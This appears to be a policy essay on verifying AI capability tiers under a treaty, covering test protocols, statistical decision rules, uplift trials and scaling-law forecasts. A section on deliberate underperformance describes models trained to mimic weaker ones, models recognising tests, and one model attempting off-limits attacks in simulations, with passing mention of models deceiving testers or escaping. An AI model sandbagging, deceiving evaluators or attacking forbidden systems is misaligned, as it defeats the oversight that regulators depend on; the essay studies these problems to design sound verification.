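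Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, did matter. Higher temperatures made one of the two models worse while hardly affecting the other. The sensitive model is Model E in the full report but Model F in UK AISI's summary, and a treaty secretariat would need records without such discrepancies.

Even with identical settings, a model may solve a task once and fail it the next time. In ten attempts at each of the 79 tasks in the easier benchmark, Model E solved 39 tasks in some attempts but not others, and Model F did the same on 45. The uncertainty in the overall success rate shrank over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off.

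A treaty would also have to state what counts as solving a task. A model with a 20 percent chance of success on each independent attempt has an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so two laboratories could report very different figures for the same ability. The higher figure is the right one for an attack that criminals can retry easily and unnoticed, while the lower one is better if a single failure alerts the defenders or ruins expensive material.

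### The best-practice document of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has now written down some of these lessons in its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The document is for outside testers who use existing benchmarks with automatic grading. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, guidance on automated benchmark tests from the US standards agency NIST. NIST AI 800-2 was still a draft out for comment in February 2026, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

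On comparability, the document says that scoring criteria and graders should always be the same, but that prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find out what a model is capable of. This is because a model's result on a prompt that suits it badly is weak evidence of its ability. A treaty with capability tiers would have this aim.

Testers who are free to adjust prompts may fit them to the particular questions. The document therefore recommends splitting a benchmark into separate parts: a handful of items for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. It calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and they would work badly for small sets of expensive tasks. The harder hacking benchmark in the July 2025 exercise has 40 tasks, so the final score would rest on 8 to 12 of them, and a single task would move it by about 8 to 12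 percentage points.

The document also tells testers to keep full logs and record the model version, the code and the company serving the model. The same model may have materially different abilities depending on which company serves it, for instance because one stores the weights at lower precision to save money. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose its most likely next word, the way the provider groups requests can change the results.

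The document's exclusions matter more to a treaty than its advice. It leaves out agent tests, tests of safeguards, expert assessment, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with a model than with their other resources. It also leaves out how to design new tests and interpret results. A cyber tier depends mostly on agent tests, a weapons tier depends on uplift studies and expert judgement, and assigning any tier requires interpreting the results. The document refers readers to other sources for some of this, including METR's example protocol for agents and RAND's advice on uplift studies. Agents are a priority for the network's next guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

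China isn't a member of the network, and NIST describes American participation as partly a way to "counter authoritarian influence". The technical advice is mostly uncontroversial, but a treaty that included China would probably have to negotiate its own text, whether or not the network helped certify models.

### What a test protocol would have to fix

A protocol is the full set of instructions for a test. For a treaty, it would need at least the following.

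| Element | A possible rule |
|---|---|
| Model version | Testers run identical weights at the same precision, without safeguards |
| Harness | Everyone uses one published version, and records any other they try |
| Budget | The limit on tokens and time is above the point where a comparable model stops improving |
| Settings | Testers record temperature and reasoning effort for every run |
| Number of runs | Each task gets at least five attempts, and the rule says whether one success is enough |
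| Scoring | All laboratories use the same written criteria, people check a sample of automated grades, and testers re-run tasks on which the model cheated |
| Secret items | Each test draws new tasks from a restricted pool, with separate tasks for practice |

The first rule is easy to follow only for laboratories that have the model's weights. All the models in the first two exercises were open, so any institute could download the same files. A laboratory that tests a closed model through its developer's service has to trust the developer to supply the same version each time.

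Test tasks need to stay secret, because developers could train a model on published ones and raise its score without making it more able in general. But nobody can replicate a test without its tasks, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists replication by others among the network's agreed principles. The article leaves open how much information testers should share. Canada's institute has since argued for openness with exceptions for material such as weapons and cyber datasets, which are what a treaty's tests would use. A treaty could give the tasks to two or three laboratories and retire them after use. Members would then have to keep paying for new tasks and keep each laboratory separate from its own country's developers.

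Astra's run with the standard harness cost about $26,000, so five runs in each of two laboratories would cost about $260,000 for one benchmark. Though expensive for a university, that is very little for a government that wants to know whether a model belongs in a dangerous tier.

A fixed harness makes scores comparable, but Astra's results suggest that it can greatly understate a model's ability, and an attacker would not be limited to the treaty's software. If each laboratory chooses its own harness, scores are harder to compare, and a government could test its own country's model with a poor harness and report the low score without lying.

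A treaty could require both. A run with the fixed harness would let members compare models and check that their laboratories were working properly. Any laboratory could then try other harnesses and prompts within a set budget, and the highest score would count if a second laboratory could reproduce it from written instructions. Averaging the two laboratories' scores would be a mistake, because a low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. In the reading-comprehension test, Britain and Singapore could have followed the American instructions, and if they had also got about 82.7, that would have been the model's score.

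Under this rule, the higher result would still need a check for cheating and leaked tasks, because a second laboratory that follows instructions containing an unnoticed loophole will reproduce a false score. Chance and deliberate underperformance can also distort a score, even under the best protocol. The harder problem is that a government has little reason to look for the harness with which its own country's model performs best. Rival governments have a strong reason to look for it, but they can do so only if the treaty gives them access to the model.

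## Assigning a tier when the result is uncertain

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't bring it out, so a test result is a lower bound on what the model can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a paper on the limits of AI evaluation, calls this a commonplace of the field, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that failing a task does not necessarily mean lacking the competence. A treaty still has to assign a tier to the models that fail.

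Failed attempts are some evidence that a model lacks an ability. Suppose a model with a listed ability would complete a practice attack in half of its attempts under the testers' conditions. The chance of ten failures in a row would be about 1 in 1,000, so ten failures would be strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds that a modest benchmark with no bad results can be stronger evidence than a single confirmed bad result when harms occur often, but that no benchmark of feasible size is enough for rare harms. To rule out a success rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, testers need about 3,000 attempts without a success, and that rate may be enough for an attacker who can retry with little effort. Kaur checked eight test suites and found them several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic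 harms.

The weak point in the ten-failure argument is the phrase "under the testers' conditions". With a bad enough harness, a capable model might almost never succeed, and ten failures would then be very weak evidence that it lacks the capability.

### Forty tasks and a line at 50 percent

Suppose a treaty lists any model that can solve at least half of all tasks of a certain kind. A laboratory draws 40 tasks at random from a large pool, and the model solves 16 of them, or 40 percent. A different 40 tasks would probably give a different score. The usual 95 percent interval allows for this:

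> 0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 40) = 0.40 ± 0.15

The model's success rate on the whole pool is plausibly between about 25 and 55 percent, and the line is inside that range. A precautionary rule would list this model, because it lists any model unless the upper end of the range is below the line. A proof rule would not, because it lists a model only if the lower end is above the line. With 40 tasks, the two rules give different results for every model that solves between 15 and 25 of them.

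If the laboratory uses 400 tasks and the model solves 160, the score is still 40 percent, but the interval narrows to about 35 to 45 percent. Neither rule lists the model now. Ten times as many tasks make the interval only about three times narrower, because its width shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Realistic tests rarely include close to 400 tasks or runs. For example, the 6 complete attacks in 10 runs on the British practice network are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from roughly 30 to 85 percent.

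Adding more tasks reduces only sampling error. Suppose the same model would solve 60 percent of the tasks with a better harness. With the poor harness, 4,000 tasks would give an interval of about 38 to 42 percent, and the laboratory would be very confident in a score that is too low. Elicitation errors can also be larger than sampling errors. The two harnesses used for GPT-6 Astra produced scores 37 points apart, while the sampling error with 40 tasks is about 15 points in either direction.

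A laboratory with a limited budget may therefore do better to spend it on elicitation than on extra tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance. Testers can find the most a model can do by watching a few long attempts and stepping in when something unrelated to the ability being tested blocks the model, such as a broken server or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out software). They could not supervise hundreds of tasks this way.

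### Guard bands

Engineers and chemists have long had to decide whether something exceeds a legal limit when their measurements are imperfect. Their usual tool is a guard band, a gap between the limit in the rules and the reading at which the inspector acts. JCGM (2012), guidance from a joint committee of international measurement bodies, explains that without a guard band, a reading close to the limit has up to a 50 percent chance of leading to the wrong decision. A guard band makes either wrongful passes or wrongful failures less likely, but makes the other error more likely.

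Police put the guard band above the speed limit, in the driver's favour. In JCGM's example, the limit is 100 km/h and the radar has an uncertainty of 2 percent. Officers who want to be 99.9 percent sure that a driver was speeding should issue a ticket only if the radar shows about 107 km/h or more. A factory that must not ship weak parts puts the guard band inside the passing range and rejects parts that only just pass. The proof rule gives a model the benefit of the doubt, as police do with a driver, while the precautionary rule resolves doubt against the model, as the factory does with a part.

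ILAC, an international association of accreditation bodies, publishes guidance for laboratories and their customers. Its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) adds two intermediate outcomes, a conditional pass and a conditional fail. The table applies all these rules to the 40-task example, where a pass means the model stays off the list.

| Tasks solved out of 40 | Precautionary rule | No guard band | Proof rule | ILAC's four outcomes |
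|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 14 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Pass |
| 15 to 19 | Listed | Not listed | Not listed | Conditional pass |
| 20 to 25 | Listed | Listed | Not listed | Conditional fail |
| 26 to 40 | Listed | Listed | Listed | Fail |

ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before anyone takes a measurement, since the same reading can pass under one rule and fail under another. Agreeing beforehand matters even more in a treaty, because once governments know that a rival's model solved 18 tasks, each will favour the rule that gives the answer it wants.

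Anti-doping testing offers a precedent for the width of the band. *Measurement uncertainty in anti-doping quantitative analysis for prohibited threshold substances* (2012) describes how laboratories use measurement uncertainty to set the limit at which they report a violation. According to ILAC, the World Anti-Doping Agency's guard band is the same for every laboratory, however precise its instruments are. Under a proof rule, a treaty would also need one width for all laboratories. If each laboratory used its own interval, a government could test its model on only 10 tasks, and the model could stay off the list even if it solved 7. The precautionary rule instead gives a government that wants its model cleared a reason to run more tasks.

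Guard bands do not solve the elicitation problem, because they assume that errors are as likely to be high as low. In another JCGM example, a laboratory testing for nandrolone, a steroid banned as a growth promoter in farm animals, first added known amounts to blank samples and confirmed that its method did not give consistently high or low results. An AI laboratory could similarly test a model whose full ability other testers have already established, without knowing their results. If its scores were repeatedly 10 points too low, the treaty could widen the guard band below the line by 10 points. But the shortfall on an old, well-studied model may be a poor guide to the shortfall on a new one.

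### A trial with 153 novices

The same difficulty arises in uplift studies, which a weapons tier would depend on. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks that together modelled how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but not AI tools, while the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off.

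Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have reduced a novice's chance of success by about three quarters, or they could have more than doubled it.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a treaty listed models that at least doubled a novice's chance of success, these models would qualify under the precautionary rule but not under the proof rule, whichever estimate was used.

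The trial was unlikely to settle the question. Its designers had assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would succeed. The actual success rate was low, and Hong and colleagues calculate that this left the trial with only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

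The trial also did not fully elicit the models' capabilities. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The AI group could also switch freely between models from three companies, so the results could not have been used to assign a tier to any one model. Newer models arrived twice during the trial, and the results came out six months after it ended.

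A treaty could get more out of such trials by basing the threshold on the success rate instead of the ratio. The ratio is uncertain because it compares two very small numbers. The success rate is better known, since 4 successes among 77 people suggest a true rate of about 2 to 13 percent. If the treaty listed models that gave novices at least a 20 percent chance of success, both rules would leave these models off, although better-trained novices might have done much better. Testers could also score partial progress. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a pattern that does not show in the number of people who finished.

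### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

Developers can't wait for a conclusive trial, so they sometimes assign a tier as a precaution. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, the lower of its two main levels. It assigned the higher level, Critical, to GPT-6 Astra in two stages.

After expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. Its *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that the model was Critical.

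OpenAI gathered stronger evidence in those 25 days. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but the company worried that the model had seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws, and Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it target a well-protected browser and operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

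Poor elicitation could not account for these results, because they were successes. OpenAI still had to use judgement, because its definition requires attacks on "many" well-protected critical systems and its published examples concern a browser, the browser's code engine and one operating system. Under a treaty, another government might have argued that these were too few.

The episode is a fairly good precedent for provisional listing. Protective duties began when OpenAI could no longer rule out the danger, and the firm classification came after better tests. But OpenAI made both decisions about its own product and chose when to move from the first to the second. A government might leave its model in the provisional category indefinitely to avoid heavier duties or admitting what the model can do. The treaty would need a deadline, perhaps 60 days, after which a model that nobody has cleared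 moves to the full tier.

Precaution also has drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities, and warned that the new safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including network defense. The company would have faced many of these drawbacks even if Astra had turned out to be less capable.

### Deliberate underperformance

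Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, whether caused by the developer or the model itself. In their scoring proposal for the EU, Hobbhahn and colleagues consider several ways a developer might do it. The developer could make the model worse at everything, or only at the benchmark that would lower its total score the most. It could also leave the model unchanged and make little effort to bring out its ability.

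Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage deliberately low scores, because customers will think a model with low scores is a bad product. That is plausible for tests of mathematics and programming but much less so for a test of weapons knowledge, which no customer looks at, and it doesn't apply to a secret military model. They would also forbid developers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and would rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to catch violations.

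Statistical analysis of test results may not reveal that a model is more capable than it appears. *What Lies Beyond Perception* cites work by van der Weij and colleagues showing that developers can train a model to imitate a weaker one's results across a range of tests. Such a model would not fail in an obviously suspicious pattern, such as missing easy questions while answering hard ones. The paper builds on an older argument that a judge who compares observations can establish that two things differ, but never that they are the same. For a treaty, this means that a new model whose scores match those of a harmless older one may still be more capable.

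A model might also underperform without instruction from its developer. It may recognise a test, as an agent apparently did in the July 2025 joint exercise. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models may behave differently when something in the task suggests an evaluation. It adds that a model may notice a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this unspoken awareness is an open research problem.

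A model that recognises a test may still try just as hard, so recognition matters for a capability tier only if the model has also acquired some reason to sandbag, or deliberately do badly. Recognition is a bigger problem for tests of how a model chooses to behave. In simulations that tempted models to attack off-limits systems, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI presents Astra's result as better alignment, and it may well be right, but Astra could also have held back because it recognised the simulations.

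Hidden test items are the simplest way to detect that a developer has trained a model to fail published tasks, because the model's score should rise on similar tasks that the developer has never seen. They are much less effective when a model underperforms across a whole subject. In that case, an outside laboratory has to retest the model with its own prompts and tools, and preferably with some further training to bring out abilities that the model does not show when simply asked.

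The treaty then needs a rule for conflicting results. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the authority's result should take precedence if the authority gets substantially better performance using the methods the developer claimed to have used. This covers cases where a developer misreports its own test, but not cases where the authority gets a higher score with better methods, because the proposal is meant only to compare models with one another, not to measure the most each can do. A weapons or cyber tier needs the broader rule suggested earlier for different harnesses, under which the higher result prevails if a second laboratory can reproduce it.

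The condition matters because a high score may be luck. Suppose five laboratories each test a model whose true success rate is 40 percent, using 40 fresh tasks. Each has about a 13 percent chance of recording 50 percent or more, so there is about an even chance that at least one of them will. If a single high score were enough, rival governments could get almost any borderline model listed by testing it often enough. The treaty should therefore pool results from laboratories that used the same method, and let a higher score prevail only when it came from a better method and held up on new tasks. Similarly, in the nandrolone test, a high screening result makes a sample suspect, and the laboratory then runs a confirmation procedure.

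### Who has to prove what

According to JCGM, designing a decision rule is "often not a purely technical exercise", because the right rule depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If *p* is the probability that a model belongs in a tier, *F* the cost of listing it needlessly and *M* the cost of missing it, then listing is the cheaper choice when

> p > F / (F + M)

If missing a dangerous model does nine times as much harm as a needless listing, governments should list any model with more than a 10 percent chance of belonging in the tier. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent.

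Governments will disagree about how to weigh these harms because they fall on different countries. A needless listing burdens the country that has the model. The developer may face delays and extra security work, and inspectors may see company or military secrets. A missed model endangers everyone, since other governments don't know that it exists and its weights may be easier to steal. Countries with a leading developer will therefore tend to prefer the proof rule, and those without one the precautionary rule.

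There is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the country that has the model, as EU law puts it on the company. That country has the weights, the training records and the staff who know how to get the best out of the model. If a model could be listed only after someone proved it had a dangerous ability, rival countries would have to demonstrate that ability in a model they can't examine, and a government could keep its model off the list by refusing access.

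A government cannot prove that no prompt or tool would ever bring out the ability. If the treaty required such proof, the list would fill up with harmless models, so the treaty would have to specify how much testing is enough. It could clear a model for a year if two laboratories, one of them chosen by other members, had each spent an agreed budget trying to elicit the ability and both found the upper end of the interval below the threshold. A new result from a better method could reopen the case sooner.

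The burden could also depend on the duty. A government loses little by declaring a model and better protecting its weights, so the precautionary rule suits those duties. Inspections and limits on release are much more demanding, so for these the treaty could require at least that the central estimate be above the line. In the 40-task example, the government would have to declare the model that solved 16 tasks, but it would not have to admit inspectors until the model solved 20 or more in a later test. If the government refused a second test, the treaty could treat the model as having crossed the line.

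## Declaring a tier before a model is trained

All the tests described so far need a trained model. Once one exists, somebody can steal its weights, so treaty drafters may want notice and security duties to start earlier. A government would then have to declare a model's tier before it is trained.

### What chemical plants declare in advance

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare next year's activities at their Schedule 2 and 3 plants by 1 November. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, they give the expected amount of each Schedule 2 chemical, the purpose, and when the plant will make or use it. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) says these periods should preferably be accurate to within three months.

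OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 37 members that declared planned Schedule 2 or 3 activities for 2026. Four more filed nil declarations, which mean that a country expects to have nothing to declare, according to OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Anticipated Activities* (2025). An AI treaty should copy the nil declaration. Without it, other members couldn't tell whether a country that files nothing plans no training run or is hiding one.

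Members must declare any activity added to their plans at least five days before it begins. For a Schedule 2 plant, this includes a new chemical, a larger amount or a date outside the declared period. A plant that makes less than planned doesn't need to correct its declaration. The OPCW says that many of these updates arrive late, and that it often learns of a change only from the next report on past activities or during an inspection.

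Late updates to declarations would do more damage in an AI treaty because a developer controls only some of what a declaration would cover, whereas a plant manager who declares 50 tonnes can stop at that amount.

| Item | Chemical plant | AI training run | Can the operator decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Tonnes of each chemical | Planned training compute | Yes |
| Timing | Periods of production or use | Start, end and stages of training | Yes |
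| Place | Address of the plant site | Data centres | Yes |
| Method | Main activities of each plant | Kinds of training data and training method | Yes |
| Danger | Known from the chemical's name | Capability tier | No |

A government could truthfully declare everything in the table except the tier, which it can only forecast.

### Predicting loss

Developers forecast the results of large training runs with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to smaller, cheaper runs. The most reliable ones predict loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next word in a text. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form:

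> L = c / C^γ + h

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and h is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. The developer finds c, γ and h by fitting the formula to small runs. If γ were 0.1, ten times as much compute would shrink the removable part of the loss by about a fifth, because 10^−0.1 is about 0.79.

The developer can estimate the training compute, C, in advance by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

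### From loss to what a model can do

Loss is a poor predictor of the abilities a treaty would list. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites findings that models with almost the same loss can perform very differently on tasks, and that only a minority of scaling laws for task performance extrapolate reliably.

A large model's score on a hard test is difficult to forecast, partly because small models get almost everything wrong, which leaves no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving models hints, such as part of a worked solution. With hints, even small models solved some problems, and accuracy rose smoothly with the size of the hint. The researchers fitted one formula for accuracy based on both compute and hint size, then set the hint size to zero to forecast how a larger model would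 do without help.

They tried this on primary-school mathematics problems, using models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP to forecast the score of one trained with a thousand times as much. The large model scored 25.9 percent. The best hinted forecast was within 3 points of that, while a standard scaling law was 13 points too low. If a tier had started at 20 percent, relying on the standard forecast would have left the model off the list. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

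That is a large improvement, but half the hinted forecasts were still off by at least 4.3 points. The method also usually needs correct worked solutions, so a laboratory using it on a weapons test would have to write down the instructions it feared the model might give.

Other researchers are more optimistic about ordinary scaling laws. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that accuracy on several popular benchmarks rises predictably with training compute. Some of the disagreement probably comes from how much smaller the small runs are than the large one. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) finds forecasts useful when they draw on models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. But van Adrichem and colleagues found that the standard forecast was still 12 points too low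 even when they included models only ten times smaller than the target.

### Observational scaling laws

A forecaster can also use models that other people have already trained. Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks, where a family is a set of models that one developer trained in much the same way at different sizes. They applied principal component analysis, the method behind the Joint Research Centre's general scale, and the first three components accounted for about 97 percent of the variation. They then linked compute to harder tasks in two steps:

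> S ≈ θ × log C + ν
>
> σ⁻¹(E) ≈ β × S + α

In the first step, S is a model's capability, and θ and ν describe how efficiently its family turns compute into capability. In the second, E is the error rate on the harder task, and σ⁻¹ undoes the S-shaped curve, making the relationship a straight line. Ruan and colleagues use several components for S, but the formulas work the same way with one.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" fitted the second formula, which predicts task performance from S, to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. However, it calculated GPT-4's S from that model's own scores on simpler benchmarks. An untrained model has no scores, so a government would have to use the first formula to estimate S from compute, and assume that the next model turns compute into capability as efficiently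 as the last ones did.

Suppose a developer's last two models used 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and solved 3 and 12 percent of the tasks in a hacking test. Extending the curve through these results to 6 × 10^25 FLOP gives a forecast of 22 percent for the next model. If the developer also found a training method that helped as much as a tenfold increase in compute, the forecast would be 55 percent. If the treaty set a boundary between tiers at 50 percent, whoever assigns the tier would need to know about the method as well as the compute.

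If the main component mostly reflects model size, as Kearns argues, the approach improves a compute-based forecast less than it seems to. It could still help once training has started, because testers can run cheap benchmarks on the partly trained model and use the scores to predict the result of an expensive hazard test.

A cautious government might prefer to forecast the best result a training run could plausibly produce. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 models to draw a curve for each of six benchmarks. They placed each curve so that 98 percent of models with a given amount of compute score on or below it. At 10^24 FLOP, the curve for a set of hard math problems is at 54 percent. When they fitted the curves to one period's models and checked them against the next period's, the share on or below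 the curve stayed within 2 points of 98 percent on four benchmarks. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the old curve.

These ceilings suit a treaty better than average forecasts do, but the checks on them were not very demanding. Each new period lasted only three months, and Zhang and colleagues compared models only at levels of compute that both periods covered. A training run larger than any before it would be outside that range.

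### What training compute leaves out

Most of these formulas use the compute for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, often with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led the model to succeed at the tasks it attempted. Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained models were already close to the ceiling on tests of knowledge but well below it in mathematics and following instructions. A forecast from pretraining compute may therefore be reasonable for a model's knowledge but much too low for its ability to solve problems.

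Users can also get more capability from the same weights by giving them a better harness, as with GPT-6 Astra, or more time to reason. Some of these gains are predictable. Ruan and colleagues used weak models to predict the gains that stronger models would get from reasoning step by step, and from answering several times and choosing the most common answer. Nobody can predict the gain from a technique that does not exist yet, and people may use a model for years after a government declares its tier.

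Forecasts of weapons uplift are harder still, because the largest public trial was inconclusive and there is no curve to extend.

### Forecasts under the EU Code of Practice

The closest legal practice is in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Under Measure 1.1 of its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), companies estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest systemic risk tier any of their models has reached. METR's template policy (2025) includes a section for this, "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". The two-week notification under the AI Act, which depends on planned compute, is separate from this estimate.

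Under the Code, a company forecasts when it will reach a new tier, but a treaty would also need a forecast of which training run is likely to reach that tier. An international body could still use the dates to decide how many testers to hire. The dates also leave a record, so if a company repeatedly reached tiers a year earlier than it had forecast, other governments would have a good reason to add a margin to its next forecast.

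In March 2026, companies that had signed the Code discussed how to aggregate their forecasts. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, a summary of a meeting that July, mentions no result. The first obstacle is that each company defines its own tiers. Even with common tiers, the combined forecast depends on how correlated the companies' chances are. Suppose four companies each see a 30 percent chance of reaching a new tier within a year. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one will reach it is 76 percent (1 − 0.7^4). If all four depend on the same breakthrough, the chance is 30 percent.

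### If nobody can predict what a model will do

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says that "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels". Better algorithms and data keep increasing the capability that a given amount of compute can produce. If a forecast underestimates a model's capabilities, the dangerous model already exists by the time anyone finds out. The paper therefore proposes prohibiting training above a fixed amount of compute.

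Forecasts of models' scores on a mathematics test had a median error of 4 points, which is good. But treaty drafters have to plan for the worst errors, which are most likely when a developer tries something new, so a government that declared an untrained model safe would be guessing.

But a treaty can impose duties before training without a confident prediction. It could give each planned model a provisional tier using the following rules, and correct the tier as test results come in.

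1. The model starts in the tier of the developer's last model.
2. It starts one tier higher if the run will use more than ten times the last model's compute or a training method new to the developer, or if the forecast plus a margin for error reaches the next line.
3. A developer with no earlier model starts in the highest tier that any known model has reached with similar compute.
4. Laboratories test the model at agreed checkpoints, including the end of pretraining and the middle and end of any reinforcement learning.
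5. If a test puts the model in a higher tier, the developer stops training and secures the weights, and its government notifies the other members within five days. Training may resume once the developer meets the higher tier's duties.

Under these rules, a forecast can raise a provisional tier but never lower it, so a government gains nothing by forecasting a tier below the last model's. It could still submit a low forecast to keep the provisional tier from rising, which is why compute and method count separately.

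Forecasts should also improve during training. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's later scores from its scores and losses so far. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula. Scores on some of the tasks levelled off or got worse with scale, which a formula that always rises cannot fit. Testers would still have to give a partly trained model some practice with tools at each checkpoint, or they would underestimate it.

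Provisional tiers don't fully address the main concern of Scher and colleagues, which is an AI system that people can no longer control. A duty to stop training is useless if one stage of training produces a model that can already deceive its testers or escape. To guard against that, a treaty would have to limit the training itself. Stopping training and securing the weights would do much more to prevent harm from weapons and cyberattacks, which usually requires someone to obtain the model and use it.

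### One training run, from declaration to listing

Suppose a treaty puts a model in its upper cyber tier if it can solve at least half of a large pool of hacking tasks. The developer in the earlier example, whose last model is in the lower tier, plans a pretraining run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP followed by six weeks of reinforcement learning. The new model is forecast to solve 22 percent of the tasks. The treaty adds a margin of 21 percentage points, the median error of standard scaling laws in the hinting study. The total is 43 percent, which is below half, so the new model starts in the lower tier.

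| Date | Event | Tasks solved out of 100 | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2027 | The government declares the run | Forecast of 22 | Provisional lower tier |
| 10 January 2028 | Pretraining starts | | Lower-tier security applies |
| 19 February | First test, at the last model's compute | 13 | No change |
| 9 May | Second test, at the end of pretraining | 21 | No change |
| 15 May | Reinforcement learning starts | | |
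| 5 June | Third test begins, halfway through reinforcement learning | | Training continues during the test |
| 12 June | The laboratory reports the third result | 55 | The developer stops training and secures the weights |
| 17 June | The government notifies the other members | | |
| 3 July | A second laboratory reports on 100 new tasks | 60 | The model moves to the upper tier |
| 24 July | Inspectors confirm the new protections | | Training resumes |

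The first two results match the forecast, and the third is more than twice its forecast. In April, the developer had added a large set of programming exercises to the reinforcement learning, which helped about as much as ten times more compute would have. The government should have declared the change at least five days before that stage began, but it didn't, so the other members learned of it from the test.

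The third result alone leaves some doubt, since 55 out of 100 is consistent with a true rate of about 45 to 65 percent. The two laboratories' results together give 57.5 percent, with a range of about 51 to 64. Even a rule that required proof would therefore list the model, and the developer loses six weeks.

Between 15 May and 12 June, the developer may have had an upper-tier model with only lower-tier security for up to four weeks. Weekly tests would shorten this dangerous period but use up secret tasks very quickly. It would be simpler to require upper-tier security from the start of any reinforcement learning on programming or hacking tasks, whatever the forecast.

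## Who would certify a tier

Under the timetable above, a score reported by a laboratory forces the developer to stop training. A government would accept that only from a laboratory it trusted. The treaty therefore has to name a certifier, the body that determines a model's tier, and give rival governments reason to trust its findings.

### How the OPCW checks its laboratories

Inspectors from the OPCW's secretariat collect samples and analyse them on site where they can, and the inspected country may keep duplicates. If a sample has to leave the site, the treaty's verification annex requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse it. These are national laboratories that the OPCW has approved. The United States, China and Russia all have at least one, so each has its own chemists who know how the work is done and how it can go wrong.

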